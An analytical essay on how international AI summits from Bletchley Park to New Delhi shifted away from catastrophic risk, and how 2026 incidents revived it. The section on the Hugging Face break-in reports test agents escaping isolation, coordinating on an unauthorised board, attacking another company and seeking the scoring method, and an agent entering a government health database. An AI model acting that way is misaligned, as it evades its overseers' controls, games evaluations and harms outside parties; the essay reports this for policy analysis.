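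In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) told the other leaders that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity". His main points were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs. He said the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

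Vance's most substantial argument was that the companies asking for safety rules are very often the ones that already dominate the market, so leaders should ask whether a rule would help the public or the company. This is a fair test for any proposal from a large company. It is a weaker objection to the risk thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul, because those would have applied to frontier models, which the dominant companies build and which few of the start-ups and graduate students Vance wanted to protect could afford to train.

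Vance accepted that AI could be dangerous in the wrong hands, and he promised to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". Keeping the technology away from hostile governments requires export controls and security against theft, but it doesn't require agreeing with those governments on common limits.

In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, credited Vance with resetting the global debate. His speech came too late to change the Paris statement, but it may have influenced the next summit, because India's drafters knew a year ahead what the US government disliked.

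Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation to New Delhi, repeated the message there. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects dominant companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He welcomed the change in the summits' names from "safety" to "action" and then "impact", though he suspected it was mostly cosmetic.

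### How AI safety became a partisan issue

Early AI laws in American states often won support from both parties, before politicians divided over AI along party lines. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied state legislatures between 2019 and 2022 to find out what produced that support and what ended it. They surveyed 129 legislators from 44 states and followed four debates that led to new laws.

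In the survey, 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans also gave much more weight than Democrats to the views of private companies.

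The researchers identified four things that can set off a partisan fight over a new issue:

- how people define the problem
- which policy tools they propose
- who takes part in the debate
- which existing policy field the issue becomes attached to

A debate in Idaho shows how much the definition matters. Supporters of a 2019 bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that the software could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. The sponsor then presented the bill as a matter of transparency, dropped the requirement to show that the software was unbiased, and won unanimous support. In Colorado two years later, a bill on insurers' use of AI stayed focused on discrimination and passed on a party-line vote.

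The governments at Bletchley Park and Seoul had defined the danger broadly and relied mostly on voluntary tools, the same conditions that made agreement easiest in the American states. Jacobson and colleagues warn that such agreement can be a "pseudo-consensus" that breaks down once someone proposes stronger measures.

By 2025, leading Republicans were linking AI safety to older disputes about speech and race. According to Kraus, Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy non-profit of promoting safety standards that matched "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". In Paris, Vance complained about EU rules on online misinformation and about image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. Kraus accepts that people sometimes use "AI safety" to cover misinformation, diversity and climate change. The term therefore lost Republican support partly for reasons unrelated to weapons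 or loss of control.

The state study explains how such a division can arise, but it is indirect evidence about the summits. Only about 2% of invited legislators took the survey, and they answered before ChatGPT existed. The study also included only bills that passed, so it could not show where party conflict had blocked a law.

The public was less divided. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues designed a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to investigate why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue, but there are signs that it could. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow existing political divides, though beliefs about jobs may be a poor guide to beliefs about catastrophic risk.

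The argument over catastrophe also has no obvious left and right. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on a popular technology podcast. The speakers disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and much less about values. But party leaders, unlike podcast guests, have to win elections, and they can divide over a question that experts treat as technical. Since leaders and their officials approve the summit declarations, a split among politicians can change the agenda even if most voters have not noticed it.

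### Two refusals in Paris

The United States never officially explained why it declined to sign the Paris statement, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reported that American officials disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These were part of the broader agenda that France had substituted for the original. The statement left out existential risk, as the Americans had reportedly wanted, but they still did not sign.

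Britain gave the opposite reason, that the statement did too little. Five months after the summit, Twycross, a government minister, told a member of the House of Lords in a letter that the government had agreed with much of the text but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the harder questions AI raises for national security (Twycross, 2025). She added that Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

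Many people suspected that Britain was simply following Washington. Asked about this, the prime minister's spokesperson said the government was "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's social effects, said it was hard to pinpoint what Britain disagreed with in the statement. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it would keep open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners".

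Britain said it refused the Paris text for being weak on security, but a year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which barely mentions security. If security had been its main concern, the New Delhi text should have been harder to accept, which casts some doubt on its stated reason. Britain may have had other motives in 2026, such as its relations with India, but both times it made the same choice as the United States.

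Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who had championed the first summit, lost the general election of July 2024. The new Labour government had planned to regulate AI, so many observers saw its refusal to sign the Paris summit's declaration as a reversal, according to Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*. By the summer of 2025 the government had published a plan for AI opportunities but was still delaying its AI bill.

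### Europe's turn towards competitiveness

Well before Trump's election, European governments had begun to worry about falling behind. In late 2023, around the time they signed the Bletchley Declaration, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. They argued for self-regulation so that European companies could compete. France had proposed extending the act to such models only 18 months earlier, according to Kraus.

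He connects this reversal to Mistral, a French company that raised €105 million in June 2023 to build general-purpose models. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister and a founding member of President Macron's party. O warned that the AI Act "could kill Mistral" if compliance cost too much. France was willing to study the dangers of frontier AI with other governments, but less willing to accept rules that might hold back the French company most likely to build it.

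The same priorities were visible across the EU by 2025. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the AI Act. In Paris, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and listed plans for supercomputers and large AI computing centres. CSIS noted that when Macron described a European model of AI, he mentioned creativity, intellectual property and protecting children, but not safety or fundamental rights, which the Commission had stressed since 2020.

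Europe only partly adopted the American position. Macron defended regulation at the summit, telling delegates, "We need these rules for AI to move forward", according to the BBC. In his closing address, he said he also favoured cutting red tape, DW reported. The EU also kept the AI Act, which already covered frontier models, so it may have felt less need for promises about them in a summit text.

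### Summits as places to announce investment

Governments used the Paris summit to announce very large investments. France secured commitments of more than €109 billion over the following few years, according to CSIS. Von der Leyen announced €200 billion for Europe, of which more than 60 companies and investors had pledged €150 billion and the Commission would add €50 billion. A year later, Fortune put the boost from the New Delhi summit at $200 billion and called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

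These figures are hard to compare because they combine public and private money over different periods and may include spending that companies had already planned. Adding the French and European totals could also count some money twice.

Even so, the announcements help explain why hosts lost interest in risk. A leader can announce an investment on the day of the summit and promise jobs in a particular region. A leader who sets a threshold for dangerous models has nothing comparable to show voters, and might discourage the companies whose money the host wants. In New Delhi, Kratsios said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

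A government can welcome investment in a data centre and still test the models that run in it for safety. But at a meeting of two or three days, investment and safety compete for attention in the same speeches and headlines.

### What companies wanted, and what they influenced

Business groups welcomed the change of subject. Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents American businesses, called Vance's speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue (Richards (2025)). The Chamber published this three weeks after the Paris summit, so it is good evidence of what some companies wanted but no evidence that they had changed the summit's statement.

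The AI companies wanted different things. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS. Many of the firms that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had done so by then, but none presented its framework at the summit. They showed new products instead. This suggests they wanted investors and ministers to see their products more than their safety work, though the French organisers had built the programme around innovation.

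Attendance is even weaker evidence of company influence. Amodei and the heads of Alphabet and OpenAI were in New Delhi, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. Before they arrived, drafters had circulated a version of the declaration without the words "risk" or "safety". The companies could have influenced officials earlier, but their attendance does not show that they did.

Companies' voluntary pledges in New Delhi are closer to direct evidence, because they show what the companies would accept. According to TIME, these "frontier AI commitments" did not explicitly mention earlier summits' efforts to coordinate government action on AI risk. They emphasised sharing data on how people use AI, which India's organisers had wanted. The omission may therefore reflect the host's priorities as much as the companies'.

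Lobbying registers in Washington and Brussels list clients, spending and subjects. They can show that a company tried to influence a law, but not who removed a phrase from a summit statement. Stronger evidence would be a company's proposed wording that later appeared in a draft, or an official's account of a change made at a company's request.

Companies' best-documented influence on the summits was indirect, through national policy. The French government shared Mistral's objections to the AI Act and later hosted the Paris summit. Kraus thinks lobbying, including by companies much richer than Mistral, probably helped turn the international discussion away from risk. That is plausible, but Macron had supported start-ups since 2017 and may have needed little persuading.

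### Why the United States signed in New Delhi

On the Friday of the New Delhi summit, Kratsios told the other delegations, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The next day, India announced that the United States had endorsed the declaration. According to MeriTalk, the United States joined China, Russia and Iran in endorsing it, although Vance had warned in Paris against partnering with authoritarian governments.

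Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) offers a likely explanation for why the United States endorsed the declaration. The text describes its frameworks as voluntary and non-binding, so endorsing it did not contradict the American objection to international rules or new governing bodies. This is an inference from the declaration and Kratsios's speech, as the administration did not give this reason itself.

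The explanation is incomplete, because the Paris statement wasn't legally binding either, though the Indian text was more explicit. Its signatories said they would cooperate through "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles", ThePrint reported. The main theme also suited Washington better. India wanted wider access to AI, and Kratsios had come to sell American chips and models to countries that lacked access. He announced new finance for buyers in developing countries and a scheme to send technical volunteers to help them use AI.

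Relations with India probably helped too. On the same Friday, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on AI, semiconductors and supply chains, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026). It would have been awkward for the United States to reject the host's declaration a day later. The timing is circumstantial evidence, and no official has described the two decisions as a bargain.

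The declaration won such wide agreement by requiring almost nothing of the governments that endorsed it. It contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), so no government could later miss a deadline, as the Seoul ministers had with their thresholds. It is less clear that leaving out catastrophic risk helped secure agreement. The Paris text had also left it out, but the United States did not sign, and nothing public shows that Washington asked India for the omission.

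### Did rivalry with China cause the fade?

A common explanation is that governments stopped discussing danger because they were racing each other. Competition does give each country a reason to fear that caution will help its rivals. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose success caused record losses in the shares of the American chipmaker Nvidia. Kraus reports that an influential Trump donor compared R1 to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

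The United States and China were already rivals in 2023, but they still talked about a catastrophic danger. Both adopted the Bletchley Declaration that year, and Biden later discussed AI with Xi Jinping several times and agreed with him on limits to its use in nuclear decisions. In Paris, China signed the statement that the United States refused to sign, and China's vice-premier sat a few yards away as Vance warned against authoritarian partners, according to the Irish Examiner. Both countries endorsed the declaration in New Delhi, though TIME described China as almost absent from the summit, which coincided with Chinese New Year.

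The order of events before the Paris summit is also a problem for this explanation:

| Date | National politics and rivalry | The Paris summit |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | France, Germany and Italy oppose binding rules for general-purpose models | France agrees at Bletchley Park to host a later summit |
| July 2024 | Labour replaces Sunak's government | France's envoy explains why the summit is about "action" |
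| November 2024 | Trump wins the US election | France has already broadened the agenda |
| January 2025 | Trump takes office, and DeepSeek releases R1 | The draft of 30 January has no promise to monitor earlier commitments |
| 11 February 2025 | Vance speaks against a focus on safety | Officials have already settled the wording |

France had chosen its approach before DeepSeek's success and Trump's victory, so neither event can have started the change. They could have influenced the last weeks of drafting, when the promise of monitoring may have disappeared, and they made it harder for India to bring catastrophic risk back onto the agenda. Commercial competition among allies is the rivalry that best fits the earlier dates, as European governments tried to build companies that could catch up with American ones. Rivalry with China probably matters more for binding limits, which each side would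 have to trust the other to observe, than for whether leaders mention catastrophic risk at a summit.

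## What survived when leaders' attention moved on

Three products of the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits still existed in late 2026: the AI safety institutes, an international scientific report and a set of company pledges. This roughly matches Downs's view that organisations created during a surge of interest usually outlive it. But these three are not a representative sample, because other plans from the same period failed. The risk thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul never appeared, and the plan to monitor the companies' pledges disappeared before the Paris summit.

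| | AI safety institutes | International AI Safety Report | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley Park, with a network from Seoul | Bletchley Park | Seoul |
| Who pays | Each national government | Probably Britain, for most of the organising | Each company |
| Who can end it | Each national government | Britain, at least in its present form | Each company, for its own pledge |
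| Does it depend on the next host? | No | No, though editions have appeared just before summits | No, except for any official check on progress |

### Britain's institute under a new name

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the institute a diplomatic purpose from the start. The institute's evidence would "lay the foundations for technically grounded international governance", and its work would cover both safety and security.

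On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* objected that the government had "explicitly cut out" bias from the institute's work. Ministers presented the change as part of their plans for growth. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in a statement recorded in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) that a new era of prosperity was impossible unless Britain could mitigate the risks of AI.

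The narrower mandate was a loss for people worried about discrimination, but much less of one for work on catastrophic risk. In October 2025 a minister listed the institute's subjects as cyber, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Most of these are close to the original subject of the summits. Britain's institute therefore kept catastrophic risk among its subjects when it dropped some others, in the same month that the Paris statement left catastrophic risk out.

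The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation inside the government's science department. It tests leading models before companies release them, advises British and allied governments, and has more than £15 million in grants for outside research. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that the institute was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos models in 2026.

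In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is more than the £100 million Britain gave the institute's predecessor, the taskforce, at its launch in April 2023. But the new money came after attention had returned, so it is poor evidence of how the institute fared while leaders were focused on other things. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the pledge with security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The second surge of attention, like the first, is also producing new organisations. The same package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using AI models.

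The institute has survived a change of governing party and the arrival of another prime minister, Andy Burnham, in July 2026. Because it belongs to a government department, ministers can change its name, mandate or budget without consulting other countries.

### A network without "safety" in its name

At Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent for their institutes to work together as a network, CSIS reported. By November 2026 the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Trump administration also dropped the word "safety" from the American institute's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

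The new names may have helped the work continue, since "safety" had become a partisan word in Washington and few politicians object to measurement. If so, the number of bodies with "safety" in their titles is a poor measure of how much safety work governments do. But a new name can also come with different work, so the members' mandates matter more than the network's name.

No summit host controls the network. Each government pays for its own institute and can withdraw it, so the network could lose its most capable members without anyone deciding to close it.

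### A scientific report that governments cannot veto

Governments at Bletchley Park commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and Britain has done much to keep it going. Cavanaugh and Singer credit the British institute with convening the experts who write it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) supplies a citation that includes a publication number from Britain's science department. Britain therefore probably bears most of the organising costs, and if it stopped, another government or institution would have to take over.

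Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Governments influence the report through an advisory panel, to which 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one member. But the experts had full discretion over the content, according to Bengio and colleagues. Panel members give only technical feedback, and neither they nor the report endorses any particular policy (Bengio, 2025, *Second Key Update*).

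A government that dislikes a finding cannot remove it from the report by refusing to sign, as it might with a summit declaration, so the report can discuss weapons and loss of control when declarations do not. But a government that nominates a panel member has not promised to act on the findings.

The report came out more often as leaders at the summits lost interest in its subject. The scientists published an interim edition for the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. They then added shorter updates between full editions, the second in November 2025. They published the next full edition on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

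Bengio confirmed that the United States backed the first full edition of the report but declined to back the second. The panel had members from 30 countries in November 2025 and 29 by February 2026, which may reflect that decision. China continued to back the report. The second edition still came out without American support, which is fairly strong evidence that the report does not depend on any single government other than Britain.

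The International AI Safety Report had a much weaker reception at the summits. In Paris, the organisers gave its first full edition a side event. A year later, in a press release carried in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the scientists promised that the new findings would inform discussions in New Delhi. Delegates may well have discussed them, but the summit's declaration does not contain the word "safety", so it cannot have cited the report by name.

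### Sixteen promises and one count

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the least secure of the three, because they have no staff or budget of their own. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Samsung. They promised to test their models by trying to make them misbehave, and to guard against theft of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also promised to publish, before the Paris summit, frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks.

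After the deadline of 10 February 2025, a civil society group's Seoul Commitment Tracker found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly complied and six had fallen short. No equivalent count seems to exist for late 2026, and governments dropped the official monitoring that would have shown whether the other companies caught up, so this remains unclear.

Evidence about the quality of companies' safety work is easier to find. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports a July 2026 ranking in which Anthropic scored highest but the industry as a whole failed to deal with "existential" threats. A company can do poorly in such a ranking even if it has published everything it promised in Seoul.

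Some of the published frameworks contain specific commitments. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) examined those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three set out warning signs that trigger stricter safeguards, name the people or committees who make decisions, and include firm promises to halt or withhold a model if the required safeguards are missing. But a company can weaken its own rules. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allows itself to lower the required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. This is understandable for a company with competitors, but it means that the least careful developer could influence the standard for the others.

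Companies have continued to sign new pledges. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences, drafted the principles after King Charles invited the parties to a meeting in Scotland. New principles attract more publicity than a check on whether companies have followed the old ones, and they don't show whether companies have complied with the Seoul commitments.

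### The letter of 29 November 2026

The best evidence that the surviving bodies affected diplomacy is a letter from Britain's institute to Burnham. He quoted it the next day to the Liaison Committee, the senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister. In the passages he read, the institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It stressed that it remained "highly uncertain" about this. The institute also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

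Burnham then proposed four principles for international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He told the committee that his intervention had "come from the AI Security Institute." He also credited Rishi Sunak with founding the institute, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

However, the letter cannot have put AI on Burnham's agenda, because he had said in September that AI would be a priority for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. He also mentioned conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and a sharp rise in cyberattacks that used AI. The letter more plausibly affected when he made his statement and how serious it sounded.

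The institute may have more influence on what governments agree next. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered other countries its expertise, and he hopes the G20 will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The institute would then supply draft text for negotiations, which is close to the purpose stated in its founding document.

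The scientific report is more visibly connected to the UN's work through Bengio than through its text. He also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, which published its first findings in July 2026. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he warned that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. His role in both clearly links Bletchley Park to the UN, but it doesn't show that the panel relied on the earlier report.

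People also moved from government to AI companies. Matt Clifford, one of the two officials who prepared the Bletchley Park summit for Sunak, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of Parliament's science committee called this a clear conflict of interest.

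### Does the Paris Call build on Seoul?

The Paris Call of November 2026 names the Seoul commitments among five earlier efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation. Diplomats often include such lists out of courtesy, so the mention shows only that the drafters remembered the commitments. The Call would be stronger evidence of their influence if it adopted something specific from them.

The Call partly overlaps with what companies agreed to in Seoul. There, they agreed to assign responsibilities and sufficient resources to their safety work, and the copy of the Call from Government.nl asks for "defined responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight". Five of the Call's nine company signatories, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, had also signed in Seoul. Google, Amazon and Samsung signed in Seoul but are not on the new list.

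However, the Call omits the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments, in which companies had promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The Call requires developers to have a way of shutting a model down, but it does not specify when they must use it. It also does not mention whether companies kept their earlier promises. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

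The Call relies more clearly on the institutes. It gives their renamed network a role in making test methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions. Signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Those promises would be hard to keep without organisations that already know how to test models. By contrast, the Call does not mention the International AI Safety Report.

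### Why specialists still needed leaders

Leaders' fading attention to risk at the summits arguably did little harm. They had set up organisations to do the technical work, and specialists are better than political leaders at testing models and reviewing evidence. Routine work may even benefit from less publicity. There is some support for this view in the record, since the institutes kept testing and the scientists kept publishing while the declarations covered risk less and less.

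But the specialists had no power to act on what they found. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the British institute would gain binding regulatory functions. The minister replied that it does scientific research and that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. This leaves a gap, because a dangerous model can cause harm before any company puts it into use. Anthropic also chose to give the institute early access to Mythos, and could presumably withdraw it.

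A year later, politicians were asking for the powers that specialists lacked. In September 2026, the leaders behind the Call for Control wanted mandatory testing and perhaps an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). That month, the chair of the UK Parliament's science committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

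Mengesha argues that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents, and that few plans exist for coordinating a response if prevention fails. Companies prepare too little because each would bear the cost of its own preparations while everyone shared the benefit. He proposes a public register in which companies and government agencies would record in advance what they would do in particular emergencies. An institute's experts could run such a register, but only governments could require companies to take part.

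Britain has not given its own institute that authority. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. The institute will probably depend on voluntary cooperation for its findings until those negotiations end.

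## How incidents brought the risk back in 2026

Leaders turned their attention back to catastrophic AI risk in September 2026, about two months after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environments and attacked another company. Political scientists call this a focusing event, meaning something sudden and harmful or alarming that draws attention to a problem. Given its timing, the incident may explain the leaders' renewed interest, but most accidents don't change governments' priorities, and several other things happened in the same months.

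### Which events change an agenda

*After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, compares the political response to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or shows that greater harm could follow. The harm must fall mainly on one place or group, and officials and the public must learn of the event at about the same time, so officials cannot prepare their response before outsiders start asking questions.

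Hurricanes were costly but affected what Congress discussed less than earthquakes did, so the amount of damage did not determine how much attention an event received. Seismologists and engineers had organised to argue for research and safer buildings, and they used each earthquake to press their case, while hurricanes had few such advocates. Birkland added in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) that groups compete after an event, some to spread concern and others to contain it.

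Having a proposal ready also matters. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on an oil spill liability law. It passed one in August 1990, drawing on bills it had already debated.

That took seventeen months, but no standard figure exists for how long an event holds attention. Kingdon noted that an event rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself. It usually has to confirm an existing worry or be followed by similar events. An AI incident should therefore matter most if organised groups have proposals ready and more incidents become known before interest fades.

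### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with a large number of AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own. Each agent was supposed to be isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

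Though far from a catastrophe, the attack mattered to diplomats as evidence, because the agents had acted against the wishes of the company running them. The ministers at Seoul had listed evading safeguards as something a future model might do, and officials could now point to a case where this had happened. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

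The incident meets most of Birkland's conditions. It was sudden, nothing quite like it had happened before, and it suggested that worse could follow. But officials and the public did not learn of it all at once, as his remaining condition requires. METR published its findings in August. On 21 September, as the UN General Assembly's main week began, the UN's scientific panel on AI described the attack in detail, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Two days later, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. iTnews' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks* (2026) appeared beside a headline about an "infiltrated" Medicare data portal.

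The public depends on companies and investigators to reveal what happened in incidents involving AI agents, whereas everyone learns of an earthquake the same day. Each new disclosure can start another round of news, which probably helped keep attention on the subject from July until the leaders met in September. This dependence also means that a company could prevent a similar incident from becoming a focusing event by saying nothing.

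### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Yoshua Bengio co-chairs, in 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres described its purpose as giving all countries the same evidence to work from, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The panel also publishes short briefs on particular subjects.

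The panel's September brief, on AI agents, warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. Another brief, on helping countries test AI systems in their own languages, came out on 22 November, the day before a summit in Barbados. The panel seems to time its briefs for meetings where leaders can use them, though it has no power to make anyone act on them.

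### Company leaders call for restraint

In early September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in AI development. He acknowledged that Chinese companies could eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI also cut back his company's development that month and wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". One pause in training and evaluating OpenAI's most capable models lasted from 20 September to 1 October, spanning the whole UN week, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

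One Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at what he considered reckless risks, and a senior safety researcher at the company estimated a 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade.

Company heads had issued warnings since 2023, when three of them signed the statement on extinction. The actions of September 2026 are better evidence that the companies were worried, because a slowdown gives competitors time to catch up, while signing a statement requires almost no sacrifice. The companies may also have hoped that rules would slow their competitors.

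### Five diplomatic responses in nine weeks

| Date in 2026 | Text or meeting | Who signed or took part at first | Later total | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for Control | 20 states and the European Commission | 32 states and the Commission by 20 November | None |
| 23 September | UN Security Council meeting | The Council's 15 members and four invited speakers | – | No new obligations |
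| 25 September | US–China channel on AI incidents | The United States and China | – | An agreement to communicate |
| 9 November | Paris Call | 9 states and 9 companies | 18 leaders of states and 11 AI leaders by 23 November | None |
| 23 November | Bridgetown summit | About 150 expected participants | – | No negotiated text |

### The Call for Control

The leaders who signed the Norwegian and Finnish call said they were acting because AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards" and getting into real-world systems without permission, and because leading scientists and executives were warning about the pace of development.

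They made three requests, in the text published by the President of Finland. They asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when models reach certain capability levels.

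The last idea partly revives the risk thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul, although the leaders did not say where the thresholds should lie. Oddly, the leaders also asked companies for "mandatory" testing, but only governments can make testing mandatory, and the request to governments does not mention it.

The call's first signatories were mostly small and medium-sized countries. They included none of the countries that had hosted a summit in the series (Britain, South Korea, France and India), nor Switzerland, the next host. The United States and China were also missing. By 20 November, 32 states had signed the call, according to Global Issues, about a third as many as had endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

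### The Security Council on 23 September

The Security Council first met on AI in July 2023, under Britain's presidency, when China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. It debated AI again in September 2025. The 2026 meeting was the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

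France called the meeting because it held the Council's rotating presidency that month. It argued that AI makes it easier to obtain expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons, so the subject falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age.

The four invited speakers were Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face. The Council heard from the company whose agents carried out the July attack and the company they attacked. Altman told the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing.

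According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, Bengio told the Council that AI companies themselves admit the risks are catastrophic, and he called for governments to license frontier AI. This was the most demanding request, and it would require developers to get a government's permission, as airlines and drug companies do.

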